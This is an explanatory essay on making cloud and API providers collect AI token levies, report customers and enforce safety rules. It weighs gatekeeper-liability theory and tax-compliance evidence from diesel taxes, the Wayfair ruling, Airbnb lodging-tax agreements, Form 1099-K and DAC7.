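# Cloud and API Providers as Tax Collectors, Reporters and Enforcers for AI Oversight

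## What would cloud and API providers be asked to do?

Governments often impose a legal duty on companies that stand between them and the people they want to tax or regulate. Such a duty is called an intermediary mandate. Banks verify their customers' identities and keep records that help trace illicit money. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Van Loo (2020) notes in *The New Gatekeepers* that conscripting businesses was crucial in putting the personal income tax into practice. The case for these mandates is mostly practical, because a few large firms with accounts, lawyers and a fixed address are easier to supervise than millions of individuals.

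In recent years, researchers and legislators have proposed intermediary mandates for artificial intelligence (AI). Depending on the proposal, cloud and API providers would have to collect a tax on AI use, tell the government who is using AI and how much, or cut off customers who break safety rules. A cloud provider rents out computing power, including the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and an API provider sells access to a running AI model over a network, usually billing by use.

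### One request, several companies

Suppose an accountant asks a bookkeeping application to explain an odd entry in a client's ledger. The firm behind the application has probably not built its own AI model. Its software adds instructions and the relevant lines of the ledger to the question, then sends everything to a reseller, a company that offers many firms' models under one account and one bill. The reseller forwards the request to an API provider, where software splits the text into tokens, small units that are often a word or part of a word. The model then produces its reply token by token. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, while training is the much longer computation that creates the model. The inference runs on chips in a cloud provider's data centre, and the reply returns to the accountant by the same route.

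Each company in the chain bills in its own unit. The accountant probably pays a monthly subscription. The application firm and the reseller pay for tokens, typically at the fixed price per token that *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The API provider pays the cloud provider for machines and time. The same question about a ledger is therefore billed as part of a flat fee, as a few thousand tokens and as a little chip time, and a tax authority would have to choose which to tax.

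The companies also know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a developer who knows how a model tends to fail but not how people will use it, and a user who understands the purpose best but may not know the model's limits. The cloud provider can know less than either. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a data centre operator knows little about a customer's work beyond how many chips of which type it uses, when they run, and how much internet traffic passes through them.

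The number of separate companies involved varies a good deal. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among about 9,700 organisations from public documents and notes that one organisation frequently holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, develops models, sells access to them and runs ChatGPT. Google trains its Gemini models, sells access to them and owns the data centres too. Anyone with enough hardware can also self-host an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters, without using an API provider. If they own the hardware, they don't need a cloud provider either.

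These mandates are proposed because large-scale AI use still depends on a few companies. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) says that nearly all AI deployments depend on companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) says more cautiously that most deployments, particularly large ones, run on clusters that cloud providers own.

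### Collecting, reporting, enforcing

A provider collects a levy by adding it to the customer's bill and paying it to the government. Online marketplaces in the United States already do this under marketplace facilitator laws, which make them charge sales tax on what their sellers sell. The AI version is a token levy, a tax on each use of a model. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose in *Position* that the levy be a percentage of the tokens' price, so a 10% levy on a dollar's worth of tokens would be ten cents. The AI company would pay it, and the cloud provider that ran the inference would count the tokens and report the amount due. The levy would apply only to final consumption, so the accountant's question would presumably be exempt because it was asked for business. The application firm is likely to be the only company in the chain that knows the question's purpose.

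A provider with a reporting duty gives the government information but does not collect tax. An online marketplace with this duty sends the tax authority a yearly statement of what each seller took in, and the authority compares it with the seller's own return. In AI, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 sought to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers (known in banking as a know-your-customer rule) and tell the government when one of those customers trained a highly capable model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

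Enforcing means withholding service. A marketplace might have to close the account of a seller who will not supply a tax number, and a cloud provider might have to take a dangerous model offline. *Deployment Corrections* suggests that cloud providers, like developers, may be able to remove a model from use entirely, but that only developers can restrict particular features.

A provider that collects a tax needs to know the price or quantity of what it sells, and one that reports needs to know who its customers are. A provider that enforces rules has to decide whether someone has broken one, which is outside the billing department's role.

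### When should a gatekeeper answer for others?

Lawyers have argued about this for a long time in connection with accountants, underwriters and other professionals whose clients commit fraud. The usual starting point is Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman set four conditions for using it, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes and then takes to the internet. In paraphrase:

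1. The misconduct is serious, and no workable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Gatekeepers have no private incentive, or too weak a one, to stop it themselves.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever other suppliers the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper with policing duties becomes harder for everyone to deal with.

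Safety rules for AI fit these conditions reasonably well where the wrongdoer is an anonymous customer whom fines won't reach. A token levy fits them less well, since the misconduct would be failing to pay, not using AI. The largest sellers of AI are also few, solvent and easy to find, so a government could tax them directly, without conscripting anyone. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) raises a more general version of this difficulty. Gatekeeper liability supplements direct liability, so its defenders have to show that the two together deter wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and Tuch thinks the conditions for showing that are numerous and hard to establish. The case for using a go-between to tax AI is stronger where direct collection is weak, for instance with small or foreign sellers who rent their machines from a large cloud provider.

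How much the law requires of a gatekeeper also matters. Zittrain describes three gatekeeper roles from Kraakman's article. A whistleblower reports misconduct it detects to the authorities, a bouncer turns away customers who don't meet a simple criterion, and a chaperone monitors a client closely over a long relationship. A cloud provider that refuses customers without a licence would be a bouncer. An API provider that had to judge whether a series of chemistry questions added up to a weapons project would be a chaperone, and would need to understand its customers' business about as well as their lawyers do.

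### The four roles of a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to fit cloud providers into this tradition. It gives providers of computing power, or "compute", four roles. As securers, providers protect AI models from theft and attack. As record keepers, they hold high-level information about how much computing power each customer used, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. As verifiers, they check a customer's identity, whether a job is training or inference, and whether a training run is large enough that it must legally be reported. As enforcers, they limit or cut off computing power, for example by declining to run an unlicensed model.

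Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government separately from their four roles. In many cases, they would have providers share their records only when existing law requires it, as with a warrant. They reserve routine reporting for cases such as very large training runs. Irwin and colleagues later added the role of tax collector, building on those of record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

Two features of the scheme limit how widely it can be applied. First, Heim and colleagues define compute providers to exclude companies that sell ready-made access to a model, so their argument does not cover most API providers, though they say the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate those companies too. Second, they consider only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the few companies able to build or deploy them, with workloads that cost tens to hundreds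 of millions of dollars. They rely on this narrow scope to answer the privacy objection, because data protection law protects individuals more strictly than companies. That answer would not work for a levy on every use of AI or a duty to identify every API customer, since either would affect ordinary people and small firms.

### Reporting on others and reporting on oneself

Third-party reporting is when someone other than the taxpayer gives the tax authority information about the taxpayer. For example, a marketplace may report what a seller earned. The tax at stake is mostly the seller's, and the seller also files a return, which the authority can compare with the marketplace's report.

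An API provider that owns its model earns the revenue from its token sales, so if it reports them for a levy, it reports on itself. Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bill with such a levy, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), on August 6, 2026. It would tax companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build) or sell access to one, among others, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes the tax base as either the value of tokens or revenue. A company selling its own model would therefore owe tax on its own sales. This may be a good tax, but evidence that marketplaces raise compliance among their sellers does not show that it would work.

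One company can be a third party for one purpose and a self-reporter for another:

| Who reports | On what | Kind of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace | Its sellers' sales | Third-party |
| Cloud provider | Computing that an unrelated AI company uses | Third-party |
| API provider | Its customers' identities and conduct | Third-party |
| API provider running another firm's model | Sales of that model | Partly both |
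| API provider that owns its model | Its own token sales | Self-reporting |
| Company that owns both model and machines | Its own sales and computing | Self-reporting |

Self-reporting is a particular worry here because, as Irwin and colleagues point out, only the model provider has full access to the process that generates a reply, so it can misstate how many tokens it used. Providers already have a reason to overstate the number when billing customers, and a levy would give them a reason to understate it to the government. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* offers a statistical test that, under stated conditions, is guaranteed to eventually catch a provider that misreports. The test assumes a trusted auditor who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. For a privately held model, the provider would have to grant that access or the law would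 have to compel it.

Irwin and colleagues' own remedy is to have the cloud provider do the checking. They would apply the same requirements to a company that is both the cloud provider and the model provider. Heim and colleagues similarly would not exempt a large technology company because it calls its computing internal. Covering these companies closes a loophole, but it doesn't provide the independence that was the reason for bringing in the cloud provider. This problem affects some of the largest AI companies.

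### Four tests

Whether an intermediary mandate is likely to work, for a lodging website or for a data centre, depends largely on four things.

The intermediary has to be able to see the activity. A marketplace that handles the payment sees the price and the seller, while a cloud provider sees machine time. An API provider sees tokens, but may not know who the end user is if the request came through a reseller.

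A provider also needs a reason to comply. Tuch observes that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. Van Loo adds that a company can replace an auditor who refuses to sign, whereas a large firm policing its own suppliers can ruin them by no longer buying from them. Cloud providers fall between these cases, because the AI company is a paying customer and sometimes a partner, but would struggle to find tens of thousands of chips elsewhere at short notice. Badly designed liability rules can also reward a company for not monitoring. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a defamatory newsletter because the court treated it as a passive conduit. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy screened what its users posted.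 The court conceded that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less.

Users may also be able to go elsewhere. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, argues that when misconduct is intentional, the success of gatekeeping depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can contract around honest gatekeepers. Sometimes they need no other gatekeeper at all. Zittrain describes how later file-sharing programs removed the central service that a court could shut down. The nearest equivalent in AI is self-hosting an open-weight model, though using a foreign API provider takes less work.

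Last, the government must be able to check what the intermediary tells it. When the cloud provider and the AI company are unrelated, an authority can in principle get a separate account of the same use from each. When they are one firm, it has only that firm's account and whatever it can piece together from customers' invoices or an inspection of the machines. Even finding out which case applies takes some work. Cen and colleagues warn that public documents omit private deals, so an authority that relied on those documents would lack a full list of whose models run on whose chips.

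## Does compliance rise when the platform collects the tax?

According to the textbook theory of taxation, it makes no difference who remits a tax, meaning who sends it to the government. Suppose a city puts a $10 tax on a night in a rented room. If the host remits it, the host might charge $107 and send $10 to the city. If the guest remits it, the guest will offer the host less, so the host charges $97 and the guest sends the city $10. Either way, the guest spends $107 and the host keeps $97. They care only about those amounts, so they also agree on the same number of nights.

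On this view, a government gains nothing by having a platform collect the tax, but the theory assumes that whoever owes the tax pays it. *Does It Matter Who Writes the Check to the Government?* (Slemrod 2008) argues that the result fails in all real tax systems because people avoid and evade taxes. Some remitters cost more to supervise than others, and the chance to evade changes how much people want to buy or sell. For example, a host who never intends to send the city its $10 can charge less than an honest host and still earn more.

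### Moving the diesel tax up the supply chain

Economists can test this with diesel taxes in the United States. Diesel passes from prime suppliers, who store it at bulk terminals, to regional distributors and then to filling stations, and states have collected the tax at each stage. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Kopczuk, Marion and colleagues, 2016) found that when states collected from wholesalers instead of retailers, revenue rose and consumers bore more of the tax. An earlier version, *Do the Laws of Tax Incidence Hold?* (2013), counts 29 changes in the point of collection between 1986 and 2006, 28 of which moved it up the supply chain.

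Part of the paper's evidence on evasion is indirect and comes from prices. In the simplest version of its model, filling stations are identical and new ones can open freely, so competition makes stations pass their savings from evasion on to drivers. If stations hide a fifth of their gallons, the tax costs them only 80 percent of the official rate, and the pump price rises by only 80 percent of the tax. This share, called pass-through, should rise when collection moves to someone who can hide less.

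Compliance rose when states moved fuel tax collection from filling stations to distributors or prime suppliers. Where states collected from stations, about 88 percent of a tax increase reached the retail price. Pass-through was about 10 percentage points higher where they collected from distributors and 21 points higher where they collected from prime suppliers. The rate for prime suppliers is statistically indistinguishable from full pass-through. The number of taxed gallons also rose, by 6.7 percent when a state moved collection from stations to distributors and by 8.2 percent when it moved collection from stations to prime suppliers.

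Evasion is the most likely explanation for the jump in pass-through. The jump came at the date of the change, with no upward drift beforehand, and Kopczuk and colleagues found few systematic differences between the states that switched and the others. But states chose when to switch, so something else might have changed at the same time.

Moving diesel tax collection from distributors to prime suppliers did not clearly increase the number of gallons taxed. Most of the revenue gain from collecting higher in the supply chain seems to have come from no longer relying on many small stations to remit the tax. Large API providers and the cloud providers behind them are both big firms, so the diesel record gives a government little reason to expect that collecting from the cloud provider instead would raise more revenue.

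Upstream collection can also make misreporting easier. Heating oil is chemically much the same as diesel but untaxed, so a supplier or distributor can sell road fuel and report it as heating oil. A filling station can't easily do this, because nearly everything it sells goes into vehicles. From October 1993, terminals had to add red dye to untaxed fuel, so inspectors could catch evaders by checking a truck's tank. That month, reported sales of diesel for road use rose by 25 to 30 percent. The exemption for business use in Irwin and colleagues' token levy could invite similar misreporting, and tokens can't carry a physical marker like dye.

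### What *Wayfair* changed

Most of the evidence on platforms comes from the American sales tax. A shop adds the tax to the customer's bill and sends it to the state, but for half a century states could not require this of sellers with no physical presence there, such as a store or warehouse. *Wayfair* (Bruce, Fox and Shute, 2023) traces the rule to two Supreme Court decisions, *National Bellas Hess* in 1967 and *Quill* in 1992.

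When an out-of-state seller did not charge sales tax, the buyer still owed the state a "use tax" at the same rate and was supposed to calculate and pay it without being asked. Few people knew about it. *Remote Sales Tax* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, cites a study of the 27 states that let residents pay use tax on their income tax returns, which found that only about 1 to 2 percent of those returns included any.

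South Dakota, which has no state income tax and depends heavily on its sales tax, passed a law in 2016 that conflicted with *Quill*. It applied to any out-of-state retailer with at least $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions in the state. According to SCOTUSblog, the state sued several online retailers, and Wayfair, Overstock.com and Newegg.com contested the suit. In June 2018 the Supreme Court overruled both of its earlier decisions by five votes to four in *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc., No. 17-494*. The ruling let states move the job of remitting the tax from the buyer to the seller, without creating a new tax or changing a rate.

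States then passed two kinds of law. An economic nexus law makes an out-of-state seller above a certain size collect tax on its own sales. A marketplace facilitator law instead makes platforms such as Amazon, eBay and Etsy collect the tax on their sellers' sales. GAO reports that by June 2021, all 45 states with a sales tax and the District of Columbia had economic nexus laws, and all of them except Oklahoma required platforms to collect. Oklahoma lets platforms report their sellers' sales instead of collecting the tax.

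Only the marketplace laws require an intermediary to collect the tax. A retailer that collects under an economic nexus law is reporting its own sales, much as an API provider would if it remitted a levy on its own tokens. The marketplace laws also cover more sellers, because every state exempts small remote sellers but a platform generally has to collect for all its sellers regardless of size. Amazon said in 2021 that it had more than 500,000 small and medium-sized sellers in the United States. That year, the state with the most remote businesses remitting sales tax had about 53,700.

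States define marketplaces differently. Maryland's definition covers a business that lists the product, takes the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller. Some other states also include websites that list products but never handle the money. A platform that handles the payment can withhold the tax from it, but one that only lists products would have to collect the tax from someone else. The same distinction would apply to AI resellers, since some bill the customer and others might only introduce the customer to the seller.

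### Revenue after *Wayfair*

Fox, Hargaden and Luna (2022), in *Statutory incidence and sales tax compliance*, estimated that the change raised state sales tax revenue by 7.9 percent. Their method relies on states' rules taking effect at different times. New York announced that its rules applied as soon as the Court ruled, while Missouri's took effect only in January 2023. In an early draft of the paper (2019), they explained that this allows a difference-in-differences comparison, in which they took the change in revenue in states whose rules had started and subtracted the change over the same months in states whose rules had not. This should cancel out anything that affected all states alike, such as a good Christmas for retailers. The draft used monthly revenue for all 45 states, going back to January 2010.

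Two of the results support the view that the extra revenue came from better compliance. First, the gain came mainly in states with strict compliance standards. Bruce and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original study, add that collections were higher in states with a lower sales threshold, where more sellers had to remit. Second, barcode-scanner price data showed that shoppers paid the whole tax, as one would expect if they had not been paying a tax they legally owed. The extra tax fell mostly on higher-income households.

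The 7.9 percent is a share of all sales tax revenue, including what ordinary shops collect. E-commerce made up less than 10 percent of retail sales when the Court ruled. An increase of this size suggests that a large part of the tax due on remote purchases had gone unpaid, though remote sales also include mail order and purchases by businesses.

The estimated gain rose from 1.6 percent in the 2019 draft to 5.4 percent in a later draft, *Statutory Incidence and Sales Tax Compliance* (2021). The 2019 draft used data that ended in April 2019, when many of the state rules were only months old. The most likely reason for the increase is that later versions covered more months under the new laws and more states that had them. The pandemic may also have contributed, because it pushed shopping online just as the marketplace laws were taking effect, perhaps more in some states than in others.

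Fox and colleagues measured the whole shift from buyers to sellers, so their figure can't show how much of the gain was due to platforms. Agrawal and Shybalkina (2024), in *Remittance Rules and the Distribution of Local Tax Revenue*, measured the change in two steps, using frequent, detailed data on the sales taxes that counties and towns levy on top of the state's. Revenue in the average locality rose by 5.4 percent after *Wayfair*, and by a further 5.1 percent once states required platforms to pay the tax on behalf of their sellers. Together the increases come to about 10.8 percent if the second is measured from the level reached after the first.

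The 5.1 percent increase is probably the best single estimate of what a marketplace mandate adds. It came on top of a reform that already made larger out-of-state retailers collect, so it mostly reflects smaller businesses that sell through a platform. Small towns and counties gained substantially and large jurisdictions gained much less, so total local revenue probably rose by a smaller percentage than revenue in the average locality. This pattern makes sense because the tax usually goes to the place with the shops when a small-town resident drives to a shopping centre, but generally goes to the place of delivery when the same person orders online.

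### What the GAO figures add

In early 2022, GAO surveyed state revenue departments about tax from remote sales. For 2018, 22 states reported a total of $3.2 billion, and for 2021, 33 states reported $23.3 billion. Those totals overstate the growth because more states answered for the later year. The average per reporting state rose nearly fivefold, from about $146 million to $707 million. Over the same period, online retail sales grew by about 89 percent, according to Census Bureau figures in the report. Growth in online shopping therefore explains only a minor part of the increase, even allowing for differences between the two groups of states.

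GAO scaled the answers up by population and estimated that all states together collected about $30.2 billion from remote sales in 2021, including about $16 billion through marketplaces. Some of that $16 billion might have been paid anyway. Some states could not separate a marketplace's own sales from its sales for others, and some totals may include sellers with a physical presence in the state, who had to collect the tax even before *Wayfair*.

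The same survey shows how much easier platforms make the tax authority's work. In the 13 states that supplied the necessary data for 2021, average revenue per sales tax return was:

| Who filed the return | Average state sales tax per return |
|---|---|
| Marketplace facilitators | $4.9 million |
| All remote sellers, including those selling through marketplaces | $126,000 |
| All sellers | $50,000 |

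An official who audits one marketplace return checks, on average, as much money as in 98 ordinary returns. This ratio doesn't directly measure compliance, since a marketplace return is large because it combines the sales of many businesses. The remote sellers' average is also higher partly because states exempt the smallest of them. But an authority with a limited number of auditors can check far more of its revenue when a platform files.

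Sellers who still have to collect the tax themselves seem to comply less. Businesses, advisers and researchers told GAO that many were not complying, some because they did not know they had to and others because of the cost. One researcher at a private firm told GAO that in August 2021 still only a small minority of remote sellers were complying. This evidence comes from interviews, and GAO says there are no national data on how many businesses fail to comply. Some firms did pay voluntarily. The 2019 draft by Fox and colleagues mentions about 700 businesses that began paying Tennessee after the ruling, before the state required it. They remitted about $63,000 each on a yearly basis, which implies sales of around $900,000 per firm in Tennessee.

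### Inferring compliance from Airbnb prices

Revenue figures show how much more money came in, but not what share of people had been paying. The best evidence on that share comes from lodging taxes on Airbnb stays. Many American cities, counties and states tax short stays, and they originally expected each Airbnb host to charge and remit the tax. Hosts are numerous and hard to identify from a listing, so checking on them was expensive.

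Since 2014 Airbnb has signed voluntary collection agreements with many of these governments. Airbnb adds the tax to the guest's bill on every taxable booking and remits it, so the host no longer has to. *Inferring Tax Compliance from Pass-Through* (Bibler, Teltser and Tremblay, 2021) counts more than 275 agreements in the United States and suggests that online companies sign partly to avoid harsher rules, such as the restrictions New York City imposed on Airbnb in 2016. Coverage is patchy because governments negotiate the agreements one at a time. In 2025 several states were still adopting new agreements, and Ohio still ran its lodging taxes without platform collection.

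Researchers don't have the hosts' tax records, but they can see how prices change when an agreement begins. In a city with a 10 percent lodging tax, the price on the website is supposed to include the tax before the agreement. Afterwards, Airbnb adds the tax on top. A host who had been paying the tax no longer has to, and can lower the listed price by about 10 percent without changing the guest's total. For a host who had never paid, the agreement is like a new tax on guests. Guests book less, and the listed price falls only as much as the weaker demand causes it to.

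So if every host had been complying, the listed price would fall by the whole tax and the number of bookings would stay the same. The 2021 paper tested this on more than 170,000 properties in 61 jurisdictions between August 2014 and September 2017. Agreements took effect in 38 of the jurisdictions during that time and the other 23 served as a comparison. For a 10 percent tax:

- the price paid to hosts fell by 2.4 percent;
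- the total paid by guests rose by 7.6 percent;
- the number of nights booked fell by 3.6 percent.

The drop in bookings is a sign that some hosts had been evading the tax. To estimate how many had been paying, Bibler and colleagues first made the assumption most favourable to the hosts, that the whole 2.4 percent fall in prices came from hosts who had been paying and now passed on their savings. With a 10 percent tax, those hosts would account for 2.4 divided by 10, or 24 percent, of transactions. This is an upper bound, because weaker demand also pushes prices down. It would be the true share only if hosts would stop letting their rooms rather than accept any cut in what they keep.

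Estimating past compliance requires knowing how much of the price fall was due to weaker demand. That depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which hosts change the number of nights they let when the price changes by 1 percent. The 2021 paper used a figure of 2.16 from other researchers. At that elasticity, a 3.6 percent drop in nights corresponds to a price drop of about 1.7 percent. Past compliance would then explain the remaining 0.7 percentage points of the fall, which implies that hosts had been paying the tax on about 7 percent of transactions.

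Bibler, Grigolon and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Tax Compliance from Variation in Tax Policy*, estimated the elasticity of supply themselves. They needed something that changes how many people want a room without changing how many rooms hosts want to let. Their preferred measure was Google searches for hotels in a metropolitan area, on a scale where the busiest month is 100. When it rose by one point, nights booked rose by about 0.8 percent and prices by about 0.4 percent, which implies a supply elasticity of about 2. They repeated the calculation with searches for Airbnb and with the number of arriving air passengers.

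Their sample was larger, with 241,810 listings in 78 jurisdictions across 24 metropolitan areas, and in it a 10-point tax reduced nights booked by 4.8 percent. In words, their formula is:

*share paying before = fall in price per point of tax − (fall in nights per point of tax ÷ elasticity of supply)*

With hotel searches as the measure of demand, this gives 0.244 − 0.480 ÷ 2.01, or about 0.005, which implies that the tax was paid on only about half a percent of bookings before the agreements. The other two measures of demand give results between zero and 1.6 percent. A different statistical treatment of the bookings data, which the authors consider more conservative, gives 1.1 to 3.5 percent.

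| Calculation | Fall in host's price | Fall in nights | Elasticity of supply | Share paying before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, upper bound | 2.4% | 3.6% | Infinite | 24% |
| 2021, borrowed elasticity | 2.4% | 3.6% | 2.16 | 7% |
| 2025, hotel searches | 2.4% | 4.8% | 2.01 | 0.5% |

Most of the decline from 24 percent comes from dropping an extreme assumption about hosts. The remaining drop, from 7 percent to half a percent, comes mainly from the larger fall in nights booked and only slightly from the new elasticity.

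The final figure is less precise than it looks because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a modest error in either would change it a lot. The paper's tests rule out a compliance rate of 20 percent only at the lenient 10 percent level of significance, and they cannot rule out a rate of 10 percent. The method also infers compliance from prices alone, so a host who had been paying the tax but did not lower the listed price once the platform began collecting it would look like an evader. Still, the result held up in several checks. Prices and bookings in places with agreements had not been diverging from those elsewhere before the agreements took effect, and when the sample was limited to the largest jurisdiction in each metropolitan area, the highest estimate was 0.1 percent.

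Bibler and colleagues estimate that compliance before the agreements was much higher among professional hosts, defined as those with five or more listings, at 37 to 59 percent. They advise some caution, since professionals may set prices strategically in ways that distort the calculation. The figures also do not fit well with the overall estimate of 1.6 percent. Professionals make up about 16 percent of the sample. If they also accounted for 16 percent of bookings and no other hosts paid the tax, overall compliance would have been 6 to 9 percent, which is well above 1.6 percent but within the range that the tests cannot rule out.

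Collection by the platform raised compliance so much on Airbnb because most hosts were small, hard to find and perhaps unaware that they owed tax. The leading sellers of AI services are probably more like Airbnb's professional hosts, so having an intermediary collect a tax on tokens would raise compliance less. Small resellers and application firms might be more like the casual hosts.

### What the missing tax was worth

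Bibler and colleagues estimate that evasion cost governments $178 per property per year. The calculation multiplies an average price of $108.67 a night by 1.39 nights a month, 12 months and an average tax rate of 9.8 percent:

$108.67 × 1.39 × 12 × 0.098 ≈ $178

The price and the number of nights are predicted as if everybody had paid the tax, so the calculation already accounts for bookings the tax would have discouraged. With 14,296 nights booked per month, the average jurisdiction loses about $1.83 million a year.

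This figure depends heavily on the 1.39 nights, the predicted average before the agreements in jurisdictions that later signed one. Across the whole sample, the average property had 5.75 nights booked per month, which would give about $735 in the same formula. The 2021 paper, whose sample averaged about six nights, found a gain of at least $69 per property per month, or $828 a year. It seems fairly safe to conclude that very few casual hosts paid, but how much revenue a city should expect from an agreement is much less certain. A city could estimate this better from its own booking numbers.

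### Compliance afterwards

Calculating how far compliance rose requires knowing its level after an agreement, which neither Airbnb paper measures. Both assume it is full or practically full, because Airbnb charges the tax on every applicable booking at the point of sale.

Bibler and colleagues give reasons to think that few bookings moved off the platform to avoid the tax. Airbnb does not let guests and hosts exchange contact details before booking, which makes private deals harder. Rival home-sharing websites had a small share of the market and could not offer hosts as many guests. The 2021 study also found that the number of properties listed did not change significantly after agreements began, though it might have fallen if hosts were moving elsewhere.

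These reasons are plausible but indirect. Some of the fall in nights booked could be stays that the same host and guest arranged privately, for instance on a second visit, which data from Airbnb's website would not show. The method can in principle estimate compliance after an agreement takes effect, but only if tax rates then change enough, and in this sample they changed too little. The assumption about later compliance affects the estimated size of the improvement but not the estimate of compliance before the agreements, because in the Airbnb case the formula for that estimate works whatever happened afterwards.

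The assumption also covers only what guests pay to Airbnb. The studies use prices and bookings that a data company collected from the website, and these do not record tax payments. A city would have to inspect Airbnb's books to learn whether it has remitted all the tax it collected.

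## What does reporting achieve when the platform does not collect?

A government can make a platform report what its sellers earned and leave the sellers to pay the tax themselves. A seller who knows that the tax authority has the figures is less likely to omit the income from a return, and the authority can spot an omission and write to the seller. Both effects depend on someone comparing the report with the return, or at least on sellers believing that someone will.

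American figures suggest that reporting can greatly improve tax compliance. *Does credit-card information reporting improve small-business tax compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2015) cites US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) estimates that compliance in 2006 was 99 percent for wages but 44 percent for income subject to little or no third-party reporting. Withholding may explain part of this gap, though, because employers deduct tax from wages as well as reporting them.

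Child care is a better example, since nobody withheld tax from the carers. Starting in the late 1980s, parents had to give the IRS the carer's name, address and Social Security number to claim a tax credit for child care. Claims for the credit fell by 31 percent between 1988 and 1989. In 1989 about 253,000 people filed as child care businesses for the first time, 65 percent more than the year before. Parents lost the credit if they didn't report, whereas a platform gains nothing by reporting its sellers and may annoy them.

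### Form 1099-K and DAC7

The main American report on platform income is Form 1099-K, which a 2008 law created for payments from 2011 onwards. Companies that process card payments, and payment networks such as PayPal, send the form to the IRS and to the business that received the money. It shows the yearly and monthly totals and the number of payments. For 2011, the IRS received about 10.3 million forms covering $5.3 trillion. Marketplaces and ride-hailing apps can count as payment networks because they pass customers' money on to sellers and drivers. Under the original rules, a network had to report only on people who received more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions in a year.

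The European Union's version is DAC7, a 2021 amendment to its Directive on Administrative Cooperation, which governs how national tax authorities share information. DAC7 covers people who use a platform to sell goods, provide personal services, or rent out property or vehicles. The platform reports each seller's name, address, tax number, earnings and number of transactions, along with the fees it charged. If a seller ignores two reminders to supply the required details, the platform must eventually close the account or hold back payment.

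European tax authorities also pass reports to each other. If a platform registered in Ireland pays a host living in Portugal, it reports to the Irish authority, which sends the report to the Portuguese one. The authorities first had to do this by the end of February 2024, for income earned in 2023.

| | Form 1099-K | DAC7 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Card processors and payment networks, including some platforms | Digital platforms |
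| About whom | Anyone who receives the payments | Sellers, hosts and service providers |
| Minimum | For networks, over $20,000 and over 200 transactions | For goods only, 30 sales or over €2,000 |
| Who receives it | The IRS, the taxpayer and some states | The platform's tax authority, then the seller's |

Both reports cover a seller's revenue but hardly any of the seller's costs, though DAC7 does include the platform's fees. Income tax is charged on profit, so a seller whose revenue is reported can still reduce the tax by claiming higher costs.

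### What sellers do when their revenue becomes visible

Slemrod and colleagues looked for this in the tax returns of all American sole proprietors from 2004 to 2012. In their model, an owner expects an audit if the receipts on the return fall below the total on Form 1099-K. The owner therefore has a reason to declare that total, or slightly more, but no new reason to declare anything else. Suppose a café takes $100,000 by card and $60,000 in cash, and has been declaring $80,000. After receiving the form, the owner might declare $102,000, still leaving out nearly all the cash. The owner could also claim another $20,000 of expenses, so taxable profit would rise by only $2,000.

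The study found no significant aggregate effect of the form, but it did change behaviour among the about 10 percent of firms that declared receipts within 5 percent of the total on their forms. Up to 40 percent of these firms started filing a business return because of the form. Those that already filed one raised their declared receipts by up to 24 percent and their expenses by up to 13 percent.

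Slemrod and colleagues conclude that the extra expenses largely offset the extra receipts, but the offset looks smaller at their upper figures, a 24 percent rise in receipts and a 13 percent rise in expenses. A profitable firm's expenses are lower than its receipts, so the rise in expenses would cancel at most about half of the rise in receipts. The new expenses do look suspicious, though. Most went on a catch-all line called "Other Expenses", and firms that matched the form's total were unusually likely to report expenses exactly equal to their receipts, which leaves no profit to tax. Some of these expenses may have been genuine, since people who start declaring income also have a reason to start claiming the cost of earning it. The researchers had no audit data to settle this. Their data also end in the form's second year, and the IRS had relaxed penalties in the first, so the response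 may have grown later.

The form had more effect on businesses that probably operated only online. Among firms whose forms came only from networks such as PayPal, 40 percent declared receipts that matched the total on the form, likely because they had no cash sales to hide. A small company that sells an AI service online is in much the same position.

Firms in Ecuador offset far more. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied companies that received letters from the tax authority saying that their declared revenue was lower than other sources indicated. Companies that responded raised their declared revenue, and matched the letter's figure where it gave one. But they added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of added revenue. That left four cents of profit, on which a 25 percent tax would raise one cent. The letters concerned returns already filed, and tax authorities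 struggle to check costs from years earlier. Companies that know about a report before they file might behave differently.

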